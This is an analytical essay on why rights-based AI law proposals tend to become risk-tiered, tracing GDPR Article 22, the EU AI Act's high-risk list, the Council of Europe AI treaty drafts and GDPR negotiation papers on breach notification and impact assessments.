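# Why rights-based AI proposals tend to become risk-tiered in negotiation

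## Rights-based rules, risk tiers and four explanations

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) can protect people in two main ways. They can give rights to people affected by AI systems, such as a right to human review of an automated decision. Or they can sort AI systems into classes by risk and put the heaviest duties on the companies that build and use systems in the higher-risk classes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly takes the second approach. On a common account, many proposals begin with rights and end with risk classes as governments, legislators and companies negotiate. There are four usual explanations: classes are easier to bargain over than rights, companies lobby for them, regulators lack the means to enforce rights for everyone, and drafters copy older or foreign laws. The record is mixed, and part of the confusion arises because "risk-based" can mean several different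 things.

Suppose a company receives ten thousand applications for fifty jobs and lets software reject most of them. Article 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives each applicant a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. But the employer may automate the decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the applicant ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

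The European Union's AI Act covers the same software in *Annex III*, which lists eight areas of use. The entry on recruitment includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications" or evaluate candidates. A listed system is normally "high-risk", and its provider, the company that develops it or puts it on the market, must then meet several duties. According to Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, these cover quality and risk management, data handling, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. Most providers check their own compliance. Hiring tools do not have to meet these duties yet. The European Parliament adopted a package of amendments in June 2026, and the new starting date is 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen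 Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the package as mostly a way to gain time.

Each rule does something the other does not. If a recruiter weighs the software's ranking before rejecting someone, the decision is not "solely" automated and Article 22 does not cover it. The tool is still high-risk, because human involvement does not by itself change the classification, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines. The high-risk list therefore reaches some applicants whom Article 22 misses. But companies owe the duties on the list mostly to regulators, while Article 22 gives rejected applicants something they can demand themselves. Article 22 already applies, and the high-risk duties will supplement it from December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* notes that Article 22's safeguards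 still operate where the AI Act offers the individual nothing specific.

### Three questions to ask of every draft

A rights-based rule gives every affected person an entitlement, whatever the level of risk. Risk scaling adjusts duties to the likelihood and severity of harm, without fixed classes. For example, an employer that screens a hundred thousand people a year would have to test its software more thoroughly than a bakery that screens thirty. A risk tier is a fixed legal class, such as "prohibited" or "high-risk", that determines which duties apply. If hiring tools form one tier, the same duties apply to a tool for hiring surgeons and a tool for hiring shelf-stackers.

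Article 22 is not purely rights-based. It applies only to decisions with serious effects, which one could fairly call a severity threshold. But a court can examine case by case how seriously a decision affects a person, whereas Annex III decides severity in advance for whole categories of software.

When people describe a draft as having "become risk-based", they may mean that its authors struck out a named right, that they scaled duties to risk, or that they sorted systems into tiers. A text can go through any one of these changes without the other two. That gives three questions to put to each version:

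1. Which rights does the draft name, who holds them, and did any appear, shrink or disappear since the last version?
2. Do duties grow or shrink with the likelihood and severity of harm?
3. Does the draft place systems in fixed classes, and which duties or rights depend on the class?

Data protection offers the clearest case of scaling obligations to risk without any loss of rights. In 2014, while the EU was negotiating the GDPR, the Article 29 Working Party, a joint advisory body of national data protection authorities, issued its *Statement on the role of a risk-based approach in data protection*. It complained that people were wrongly presenting risk as an alternative to established rights. It held that the rights of access, correction, erasure and objection apply at every level of risk. What may vary is the work a company does to comply, through impact assessments (written reviews of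 likely effects on people), documentation, security measures and notices of data breaches. The Working Party added that this was not new, since the 1995 data protection directive already demanded more of companies that handled sensitive data. (Strictly, a special category for sensitive data is a fixed class and not a sliding scale, though the two are easily confused.) *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014), from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with corporate members, agreed on the main point: "Risk management does not alter rights or obligations." Regulators and business were at least using the same words, but the think tank also described risk management as fundamentally a balancing test, which rights campaigners reject.

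A text can also adopt tiers without losing rights, and a tiered text can gain protections. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) credits the European Parliament with the Act's requirement that certain users of high-risk systems assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Commission's proposal had tiers but no such requirement. The requirement places a duty on organisations but gives the applicant no entitlement. The Act also contains a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for high-risk systems, so it matters who holds a right as well as whether the text mentions one. A text could also lose a right without gaining a tier, for example if drafters deleted a right to human review and put nothing in its place.

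Scaling obligations to risk is also distinct from sorting systems into tiers. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) treats a burden proportionate to risk as the aim of the Commission's proposal and tiers as the means. In *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers argues that the tiers can work against this aim, because the Act relies on closed, predefined categories where a consistent risk-based law would look at the concrete danger. A simple tool that finds duplicate entries in a dataset can fall into a listed area, and its provider then has to show that it deserves an exemption. Ebers's paper acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies. That is a reason to read it as an argument for lighter duties, but the distinction holds regardless of the funding.

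### Is a right a way of regulating risk?

Orwat and colleagues give the most useful definitions. They use "risk regulation" to mean state intervention in markets or society to control possible harm. This includes the risk-based approach, which adjusts regulatory effort to the level of risk, partly to avoid stifling innovation and partly to save the regulator's resources. It also includes the rights-based approach, which they call "another form of risk regulation" and whose rules apply regardless of any presumed level of risk.

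If they are right, both kinds of draft involve judging risk, and moving from rights to tiers changes who judges it and when. A legislature that gives everyone a right to human review makes one judgement itself, while one that writes tiers leaves further judgements to others. Orwat and colleagues name several of these: choosing a concept for specifying a risk, putting numbers on it, balancing conflicting values, deciding how much risk is acceptable and writing technical standards. In hiring, somebody has to decide what counts as a fair ranking and how large a gap in rejection rates between men and women is tolerable. The AI Act spreads such choices over several actors, including private ones, and Orwat and colleagues worry that the choices will lack democratic legitimacy.

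Others object to the threshold itself. *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*, published by the digital rights group Access Now shortly before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, warned that dangerous systems wrongly classed as low-risk would escape oversight. Its example was software that guesses a person's gender from the face, which people usually regard as trivial but which systematically misclassifies trans and non-binary people. Access Now wanted a human rights impact assessment for every application in every field, with the burden of proof on the developer, and bans on some uses. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, by Leufer, Hidvegi and Alessia Zornetta, later argued that the finished Act had weakened its own protection of human rights by moving away from the GDPR's approach. Leufer and Hidvegi have both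 worked on AI policy at Access Now, so the two publications are not independent. Philosophers separately reached a similar view in the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The EU's AI Act at a Crossroads for Rights*. Written before the final negotiations, it found a "systematic under-protection of basic rights" in the method of calibrating rules to risk.

The strength of this objection depends on what other law applies below the threshold. In the EU, the AI Act's main duties don't protect a person affected by an unlisted system, but that person keeps the GDPR's rights wherever the system processes personal data. In a country with no such law, the same threshold could leave that person with no protection. Orwat and colleagues point out that rights also leave a gap, because data protection and discrimination law mostly help people who have already noticed a harm. An applicant whom software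 rejects without notice may never learn that there was anything to contest. This is a strong argument for duties that apply before anyone complains, and Access Now's proposal included such duties. The group accepted that a risk assessment could follow the human rights assessment and help to settle its consequences, but its main objection was to using risk to decide whether duties applied at all.

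Several scholars doubt that rights and risk are opposites. Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, argues that fundamental rights work as legal thresholds and procedural triggers within the Act. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) sets out a two-step reading that starts with the harm a system's purpose could do to fundamental rights and only then turns to measurement. Vargas and De Gregorio observe that European risk regulation in digital policy now relies less on scientific evidence and more on constitutional values.

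Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, compare EU and American law on privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation. They conclude that the EU's rules, including the GDPR, use the language of rights but serve to manage risk and preserve stability. If so, Europe had no rights-based model to drift away from. This is a serious challenge to the usual account, but it concerns the purpose of the rules more than their content. An applicant can invoke Article 22 of the GDPR whatever its drafters intended, and a reader can check whether a later draft of an AI proposal still contains such a right.

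### What each explanation predicts

Negotiability is how easily parties can divide a text into parts to trade or settle halfway. A list of eight areas is easy to divide because a negotiator can give up one entry to win another. A right for everyone is harder to divide, though the exceptions in Article 22 show that it can be done to some extent. The lobbying explanation starts from interests, and Leufer and Hidvegi note that industry celebrated the AI Act's risk-based approach. Enforcement capacity is the staff, money, skill and legal powers a regulator has to apply a rule. Orwat and colleagues name saving these resources as one aim of risk-based regulation. A legal transplant is a rule or structure copied from another legal system or an older field of law. Leufer and Hidvegi expect tiers to spread through the "Brussels Effect", in which other countries model their laws on the EU's.

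If these explanations are to do any work, they have to predict different things.

| Explanation | When tiers or scaling should appear | Who should propose them | Which clauses should change | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiability | Late, after deadlock or in the closing rounds | Chairs and mediators, or parties that are far apart | Lists, thresholds and exceptions, above all in the most disputed articles | Tiers in the first draft, before any bargaining; disputed rights that survive intact |
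| Industry lobbying | Soon after companies submit comments or meet officials | Companies and trade associations, then politicians who use similar wording | The clauses that cost companies most: scope, outside checks, liability | Tiers that rights groups or regulators proposed first; costly duties that grow while lobbying is heaviest |
| Enforcement capacity | When officials estimate costs, or when regulators give opinions | Regulators, budget officials and the ministries that must run the scheme | Registration, prior approval, inspection and the handling of complaints | Regulators who defend duties for every case; tiers that add to their workload |
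| Legal transplant | In the first draft, or soon after a foreign model becomes public | Drafting officials and expert advisers | Definitions, names of classes and annexes that closely match the model | Tiers that predate the supposed model; wording with no counterpart in it |

The explanations overlap in practice. A trade association can recommend copying a foreign law, and an understaffed regulator can welcome a compromise that somebody else needed. Negotiability is also hard to assess, because officials who expect a fight may well write tiers into the first draft to avoid it. Relying on this argument requires evidence of what they expected. Otherwise the explanation fits both early and late tiers and cannot be tested.

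Some evidence doesn't fit neatly into one row. ECNL's *Evaluating the risk of AI systems to human rights* (2021) proposes a tier-based approach within a human rights framework, and ECNL is a group that works on civil-society law. So a tier in a draft is not by itself a sign of industry influence. The Article 29 Working Party only partly fits the capacity explanation. It wanted authorities to target enforcement at the areas of greatest risk, but it refused to let that weaken anyone's rights.

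### What drafts can and cannot show

A drafting history is the sequence of published or leaked versions of a text, together with the negotiators' papers. It can show between which two versions a right disappeared or a list grew and, if the papers carry names, who asked for the change. It is weaker on trilogues, the closed talks in which the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member governments) and the Commission settle an EU law, because a compromise can emerge with no visible author. It also cannot show why anyone agreed, since the same deletion may please a company, relieve a regulator and end a dispute.

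Hiring tools are an example. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed to class AI as high-risk when both the sector and the use were dangerous, and suggested that some uses, including recruitment, should count as high-risk whatever the sector. The Commission published its bill in April 2021, so Parliament and the Council did not invent the high-risk class for hiring while bargaining over the bill. Commission officials may have taken the class from older product law, heard it from companies, chosen it with regulators' capacity in mind, or already been preparing for the bargaining. Choosing among these explanations requires letters, records of meetings, regulators' own statements or passages that match an earlier law.

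## Drafts of the Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Between 2022 and 2024 its Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A framework convention sets general principles and lets each state decide how to apply them. The first draft gave people named rights and sorted AI systems by level of risk, but the final text does neither. Four drafts are public, so each removal can be dated to within a few months.

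### Rights and risk levels side by side

The risk levels are older than the negotiations. *Possible Elements of a Legal Framework on Artificial Intelligence*, the December 2021 closing report of a preparatory committee of government representatives and observers that had worked since 2019, proposed three levels: low, high and unacceptable risk. The European Commission had published its bill for the AI Act, which also had risk tiers, eight months earlier. The committee may have borrowed from it, but the dates alone don't prove that.

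The chair of the negotiating committee then wrote the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dated 30 June 2022. Article 7 offered people affected by AI four things:

- access to records of the system's use, on grounds that national law would define;
- human review of decisions that an AI system took or "substantially" informed, if they affected the person's rights or interests;
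- where appropriate, an explanation in plain language, with enough information to challenge the decision;
- the knowledge that they were dealing with a machine and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human.

The chair called all four "rights", although national law would govern how people exercised them and states could restrict them for reasons such as public safety or the country's economic well-being. None depended on a system's risk level, so a rejected job applicant could have sought human review even if the government did not consider hiring software dangerous.

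Articles 11 to 14 dealt with risk. Each state would adopt a method for identifying systems that posed "significant levels of risk" to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Developers and users of those systems would have to take "all necessary preventive and mitigating measures". If a system posed an unacceptable risk that nothing else could reduce, the state would need the power to suspend or ban it. Article 14 would ban some practices outright, including public authorities' use of biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions, and social scoring that leads to unfair treatment in access to essential services.

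The classes were risk tiers because they determined which duties applied, but nobody had yet worked out what belonged in each one. States were to base their method on a model in the appendix, which contained only the words "Under development".

### How governments reacted

Governments' comments on Council of Europe drafts normally stay secret, but the civil liberties group Statewatch published leaked papers with its article *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*. They include the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The comments date from early September 2022, shortly before the committee met to discuss the draft.

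Japan, an observer state, listed provisions it found "too ambitious" and doubted that states could implement. The list included the rights to human review and to know about the machine, as well as the articles on unacceptable risk and banned practices, so Japan had the same objection to rights as to risk tiers. Türkiye considered the draft too high-level and asked the chair to add detail from the preparatory committee's work, especially on risk levels and bans. Malta thought rules on social scoring and high-risk operations were out of place in a law about technology.

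Sweden asked how much paperwork the risk assessments would create and why developers had to apply "all necessary" measures rather than "sufficient" ones. The chair's next draft uses "sufficient". This is the closest the papers come to showing that a government's comment changed the text, though other delegations may have asked for the same thing.

### The risk levels went first

The next version, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January 2023, had no risk levels or list of banned practices. It kept the rights to human review and to know that a machine is involved, and the chair added the word "rights" to its opening description of what the treaty establishes. For about six months, then, the text under negotiation named rights but had no risk tiers, the reverse of the usual account.

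| Provision | June 2022 | January 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 | 2024 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records and explanation | Right of access; explanation where appropriate | State duty to ensure records and enough information to contest decisions | Similar duty, under "Remedies" | Similar duty, wording disputed | Duty covers systems that could "significantly" affect human rights |
| Human review | Right | Right | General procedural guarantees | General guarantees; human review called important | General guarantees where the impact is significant |
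| Knowing one is dealing with a machine | Right | Right | Right, unless obvious | State duty to have people notified | Duty to "seek to ensure" notification |
| Risk levels | Significant and unacceptable | None | None | None | None |
| Bans | Listed practices, plus a power to ban | Power to ban | Mechanisms for a ban | Mechanisms for a ban, still disputed | Duty to assess the need for a ban |
| Private companies | Covered | Covered | No explicit mention | Three competing options | Each state chooses how to address them |

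The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which followed the committee's first reading of the full revised text, dropped the right to human review. People affected by AI decisions would instead have "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" under the national and international law that already applied. The draft also replaced "principles, rules and rights" with "principles and obligations" in the opening article and removed "artificial intelligence subject", its defined term for the person who held the rights.

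The last named right to be removed was the right to know that one is dealing with an AI system. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal study of the treaty and its drafts, dates the removal of concrete rights to July 2023, but adds in a footnote that the July text still contained this one. The draft of 18 December 2023, which the Council of Europe (2023) published after the second reading, replaced it with a duty to notify people. The final treaty is weaker still, requiring states only to "seek to ensure" that people are notified, as appropriate for the context.

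An asterisk in the July text marks articles that the chair had drafted with the secretariat's help and that the committee had not yet discussed. The articles on procedural safeguards and on the risk-based approach both have one, so the chair and secretariat wrote the version that omits human review. They were presumably responding to delegations' comments during the first reading, though the asterisk does not show which delegations.

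The treaty's title also changed over the same months. Both zero drafts have square brackets around the word "Framework", the usual sign in treaty drafts that negotiators have not settled a point. By July the brackets were gone. The choice mattered because, as Stoyanova explains, the preparatory committee's 2020 feasibility study had distinguished a framework convention from an ordinary one, which imposes more concrete duties and gives rights to individuals. The study listed three advantages of the looser form: detailed duties might be premature, more states would agree to be bound, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. The choice of a framework convention explains much of the loss of named rights, although the July text still included a right to know about the machine.

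### "Graduated and differentiated"

Risk remained in the treaty in another form. The July draft introduced an article headed "Risk-based approach", and by December its substance had moved into Article 1. Under the final Article 1(2), states' measures "shall be graduated and differentiated as may be necessary", depending on how severe and how likely the harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law would be.

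The article's requirements scale with severity and probability, but it defines no classes of system and lists no uses. A government would have to ask more of an agency that ranks a whole country's jobseekers than of a library that sorts a few volunteers, but neither program would ever be labeled "high-risk" and become subject to a fixed set of duties. Each government also judges severity and probability itself, so two countries could treat the same program quite differently. Under the EU's AI Act, the legislature has done most of that sorting in advance.

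A threshold returned in the clauses on remedies. In the December draft, "significantly affecting" human rights appears in brackets as an alternative to having "the potential to interfere with" them. In the final text, the duty to document a system applies if it could significantly affect human rights, and procedural guarantees apply if it significantly impacts their enjoyment. Stoyanova objects that this creates two kinds of harm, normal and significant, when human rights law generally requires remedies for both and varies only the strength of the procedure. The threshold works somewhat like the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, since it depends on the effect on a person and does not assign the software to a class. But the qualifier entered late, as one of several bracketed options, as the negotiability explanation predicts.

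### What interviews add

The drafts contain no explanation for removing the risk levels. The committee's published records do not show what each state wanted, and its drafting group met in confidence. Stoyanova asked the secretariat for the preparatory papers and learned in April 2025 that they, "including the positions of different states", are not publicly accessible. This is normal for the Council of Europe, which in the 1960s rejected a proposal to publish such papers. Stoyanova concludes that nobody can document the precise reasons for the removal.

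Any account of motives therefore relies mostly on interviews. For *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) interviewed seven people in July and August 2025: two members of the committee's bureau, a government negotiator, a European Commission official, an AI expert, and one representative each from civil society and business. The group is small, and its members spoke anonymously more than a year after the talks ended. Much of the account of American motives comes from the government negotiator, whose country Hoxtell does not name, and from the Commission official, who was on the other side of some of the disputes.

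On this account, the main tension was between making the treaty precise and demanding and getting many states to join. Many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, preferred a wide membership to an ambitious text. They had little to lose, because the AI Act would bind them anyway and complying with it would satisfy the treaty. American officials had no comprehensive AI law from Congress to guide them, so they favoured general principles and wanted to limit the treaty to government uses of AI. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also pressed for flexibility.

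This fits the loss of human review better than the loss of the risk levels. According to Hoxtell, the Commission deliberately slowed the talks until it received its negotiating mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023. The chair had already removed the risk levels by 6 January. He may have expected objections or responded to written comments such as Japan's. If so, bargaining influenced the text before serious negotiation began, but there is little evidence for this.

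Hoxtell also credits the Commission with bringing duties proportionate to risk from the AI Act into the treaty. This is plausible, since the article on the risk-based approach first appeared after the Commission had joined the talks in earnest. But the January draft already contained "proportionate requirements" for contexts that posed increased risks. The Commission did not carry over the AI Act's distinctive feature, its tiers.

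Company lobbying seems to have mattered less here. Firms including Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, and business groups argued against blanket duties that might fall unevenly on different kinds of company. But according to Hoxtell, company representatives realised early on that they would find little to oppose in the treaty and held back. Fewer attended after the July 2023 draft. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because companies that already like a text's direction have no reason to lobby.

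### Companies and national security

The most contentious question was whether the treaty should bind private companies. The two zero drafts covered AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Article 4(1) of the Zero Draft included both, so Statewatch was wrong to describe the draft as covering only systems that the public sector operates. The explicit mention of public and private actors disappeared in July 2023.

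Hoxtell describes two competing models. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let states opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf, and wanted states to opt in to anything further. Its negotiators said the country could not sign otherwise. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had earlier called for a treaty "addressed to all stakeholders".

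The United States got most of what it wanted in the final Article 3. States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other companies, states must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Commission won a requirement that each state declare which option it has chosen.

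Hoxtell treats this as an exemption for most private activity. Stoyanova reads it as a positive obligation, a duty on the state to protect people from others, much as the European Convention on Human Rights already requires states to regulate private conduct. She finds the two options hard to tell apart. Her reading is closer to the wording, because the treaty does not allow a state to ignore companies altogether. The difference may be small in practice, because the treaty's official explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, allows states to meet the duty with voluntary measures and no new legislation.

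The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations on this choice. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

The Zero Draft excluded only national defence, and Japan asked how this differed from the wider idea of national security. Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without taking on significant obligations. The Commission could not agree because it had no mandate to negotiate on security, which EU member states had insisted on keeping out of the AI Act. The final Article 3 excludes national defence, as well as activities that protect national security interests, on the understanding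 that states conduct those activities consistently with international law. Of the two main negotiators, then, the Americans wanted the treaty to cover companies more narrowly and security more widely, and the Commission wanted the opposite. The final text took the narrower position on both. That is roughly what to expect if each side could refuse to join, and it is a reason to doubt accounts in which one party diluted the treaty.

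### Did the treaty become weaker?

Hoxtell reports that the civil society groups Access Now, ECNL and AlgorithmWatch warned that, without enforceable rights, the treaty would become a declaration of principles with little binding force. They wanted explicit bans and independent oversight. AlgorithmWatch argued that leaving companies out of the treaty would "send a dangerous signal". The groups could comment in plenary meetings, but governments kept them out of the drafting group.

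Stoyanova agrees about the direction. Her review of the drafts finds that negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection. Her best example is Article 6 of the Zero Draft, which concerned neither the named rights nor the risk levels. It required public bodies to have a legal basis for using AI and to consider beforehand whether its use was necessary and proportionate. Human rights law applies these tests to any interference with a right, so the draft assumed that official use of AI was always an interference. A welfare office would have had to justify its fraud-detection software before using it. In January 2023 the chair narrowed the corresponding article to systems "substantially informing" official decisions, and asked for justification only of interferences that resulted from them. The provision was gone by July.

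But she does not accept that losing the risk levels made the treaty weaker. She argues that levels also let systems avoid obligations. Under the AI Act, a system in a listed field, such as one that helps officials examine asylum claims, can avoid the high-risk class if it does not pose a "significant" risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The treaty's general obligations have no such exemption and apply to every system that could interfere with human rights. She concludes that abstract duties need not be less robust. They can also guide courts, including the European Court of Human Rights, which often draws on other treaties when it interprets its own convention.

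This answers the complaint about missing levels well, but the complaint about missing rights much less well. An applicant who wants a person to review a rejection can do little with a state's general duty to respect human dignity until a court or a national law turns it into something specific. When Stoyanova wrote, the European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a case on harm from an AI system. Her own criticisms of the notification clause and the "significant" threshold also suggest that the answer is weak on rights. The missing rights matter most in countries that have no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR.

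Some provisions did expand during negotiation. The July 2023 draft added a paragraph calling on states to eliminate inequalities, and a softer version remains in Article 10. The December draft added a clause on identifying AI-generated content, which Stoyanova welcomes. Hoxtell counts the impact assessments in Article 16 as a win for civil society, but the Zero Draft already required states to adopt a method for assessing risk and impact, so the win may have been keeping them in the treaty.

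### Signatures and ratifications

The committee finished the text in March 2024, the Council of Europe adopted it in May, and it opened for signature on 5 September. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The other signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database showed no other ratification and no date of entry into force. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. The zero drafts had required six, including four from member states. The EU is not a member state, so even if its ratification counts towards the five, at least three member states and one other party still have to ratify. Hoxtell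 thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration.

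## Negotiating papers on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation

The GDPR is the best-documented case because anyone can read the governments' working papers. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, is less secretive than the Council of Europe. The EU Council's register holds successive drafts, including some originally marked as restricted, with footnotes naming governments that requested or opposed a change. The Austrian Parliament's *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), in that parliament's own register, lists governments' replies to a questionnaire on administrative burdens. Between 2012 and 2016 the negotiators scaled companies' duties to risk but kept individuals' rights.

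The Council's Presidency rotates among the member states every six months, and the state holding it chairs the Council's work and writes the compromise drafts. Cyprus held it in late 2012, Ireland in early 2013 and Italy in late 2014. Several of the papers share the Regulation's official title, so dates are the safest way to tell them apart.

### Company size and the cost of compliance

The Commission's proposal of 25 January 2012 already required an impact assessment only for risky processing. It also dropped the 1995 data protection directive's general duty to notify authorities of data processing, and exempted companies with fewer than 250 employees from some duties, such as keeping records.

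Governments complained that the proposal would cost too much and was too prescriptive, as the Cypriot Presidency reported to ministers on 3 December 2012 in the Council of the European Union's *Data protection package* (2012). The Commission estimated that the proposal would save companies €2.3 billion in administrative work, but most governments expected the total cost of compliance to outweigh any savings. The proposal was prescriptive partly because it was a regulation, which applies directly and so has to contain the details that a directive leaves to national parliaments. Nine governments would have preferred a directive, according to a footnote in the Council's *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), dated 27 March.

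The governments broadly agreed that exempting small companies was a poor solution, because the number of employees has no bearing on how well a company protects data. A four-person firm that analyses DNA samples could do far more harm than a bakery chain with 300 staff. Germany pointed out that the same threshold would exempt 99.8% of non-EU companies from having to appoint a representative in the EU. Many governments therefore wanted companies' duties to depend mainly on the risk of the processing, with more detailed duties for higher risk and fewer for lower risk. Some added that companies were best placed to judge the risk and should answer for results, since detailed rules could produce a "tick-box" culture. Others replied that companies still needed clear rules.

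Ministers discussed three disputes on 6 and 7 December 2012. They postponed decisions on how many details the Commission could settle later by itself and how much freedom public authorities should have. On the third, they told their officials to write a stronger risk-based approach into the text to reduce "the administrative burden and more generally the compliance costs for companies" (Council of the European Union, *3207th Council meeting*, 2012).

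That is the motive the governments stated, and it is compatible with more than one explanation. Of the three disputes, risk was the only one on which ministers could agree a direction, which suggests that it was easy to negotiate. But they agreed while officials were still reading the proposal for the first time. If ease of negotiation were the reason, we would expect duties to be scaled to risk after a deadlock or in the closing rounds. Business groups, including the industry coalition ICDP (2014), also liked the approach, though ICDP's paper came 17 months after the ministers' decision. At this stage, risk was mainly replacing company size as the basis for lightening duties. The Cypriot Presidency had asked governments for ways to reduce the burden while maintaining the protection of individual rights.

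### Three clauses in five versions

In January 2013 the Irish Presidency rewrote the chapter on the duties of "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. The table shows how the wording of three clauses in that chapter changed. It splits two of them because each contains two duties with separate triggers.

| Duty | Commission, January 2012 | January 2013 | August 2014 | October 2014 | Final text, 2016 |
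|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General responsibility for compliance | Appropriate measures | Measures that take account of risks to people's rights and freedoms | Adds the likelihood and severity of the risk | Unchanged | Much the same |
| Telling the authority about a data breach | Every breach | Breaches likely to "adversely affect" people | Breaches that would "severely affect" people | Breaches likely to result in a high risk | Every breach, unless a risk is unlikely |
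| Telling the people affected | Breaches likely to affect them adversely | Much the same | Breaches that would "severely affect" them | Breaches likely to result in a high risk | Breaches likely to result in a high risk |
| Impact assessment | "Specific risks" | "Specific risks", unless the company has chosen to appoint a data protection officer | "High degree of risk" | High risk | High risk |
| Consulting the authority beforehand | "High degree of specific risks" | Same trigger; no processing until the consultation period ends | "Very high" degree of risk | High risk in the absence of mitigating measures | Same trigger |

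The clause on general responsibility requires controllers to take appropriate measures and to be able to prove that they comply. It is Article 22 in the drafts and Article 24 in the final Regulation, where Article 22 is the right concerning automated decisions. The Council of the European Union's *Implementation of risk-based approach in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2013), the Irish redraft of 28 January, made the required measures depend on the nature, scope and purposes of the processing and on the risks to people's rights.

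The footnotes do not name a government that asked for this wording. The Commission comes closest to being a named sponsor, since it defended a general duty and suggested elaborating it in terms of risk. In December the Cypriot Presidency had reported only that "many" governments saw a need for a general clause on risk. The United Kingdom wanted to delete the article. Germany, Lithuania and Portugal regretted that it had no exemption for small companies, and Belgium and Ireland thought it dangerous to attach penalties to so vague a duty.

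In its 1 March report to ministers, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), the Irish Presidency called this a "horizontal clause", meaning one that shapes the whole chapter. It also put brackets around the duty to "ensure" compliance, because some governments doubted that anyone could guarantee a result. The word was missing from the clause in 2014 but returned in the final Regulation. The final clause was therefore scaled to risk but still required that compliance be achieved.

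**Breach notification.** The Commission's proposal would have required companies to report every loss of personal data to the data protection authority, within 24 hours if feasible. Eight governments (Belgium, Spain, Italy, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and Slovakia) wanted the law to distinguish minor breaches from grave ones, to avoid disproportionate work for companies and the authorities. Twelve governments criticised the deadline, and the Presidency set it at 72 hours. The Presidency also limited reporting to breaches likely to "adversely affect" people, a threshold it took from the e-Privacy Directive, an older EU law on electronic communications.

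The threshold for reporting a data breach then rose twice. By August 2014 the duty covered only breaches with severe effects, and in September the threshold became "high risk". Slovenia suggested deleting "high" to bring the clause back into line with the e-Privacy Directive. The final Regulation drops the word for reports to the authority but keeps it for messages to the people affected. A recruitment agency that lost a laptop containing applicants' names and phone numbers might have had to tell nobody under the October 2014 text. Under the final text it would probably have to tell the authority, though perhaps not the applicants. The stricter wording came after October 2014, when the Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the earlier papers can't show who secured it.

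The Commission's proposal required a controller whose processing presented "specific risks" to assess the likely effects. If the assessment showed a high degree of such risks, the controller had to consult the supervisory authority before starting. Spain, France, Portugal, Slovenia and the United Kingdom warned that the impact assessments would be burdensome.

The Irish redraft exempted companies from the assessment if they voluntarily appointed a data protection officer, an in-house adviser on compliance. But it made consultation stricter by requiring companies that had to consult the authority to wait six weeks before they began processing, or about ten in complex cases. The March report asked ministers whether the duty to consult should exist, because some governments objected to it.

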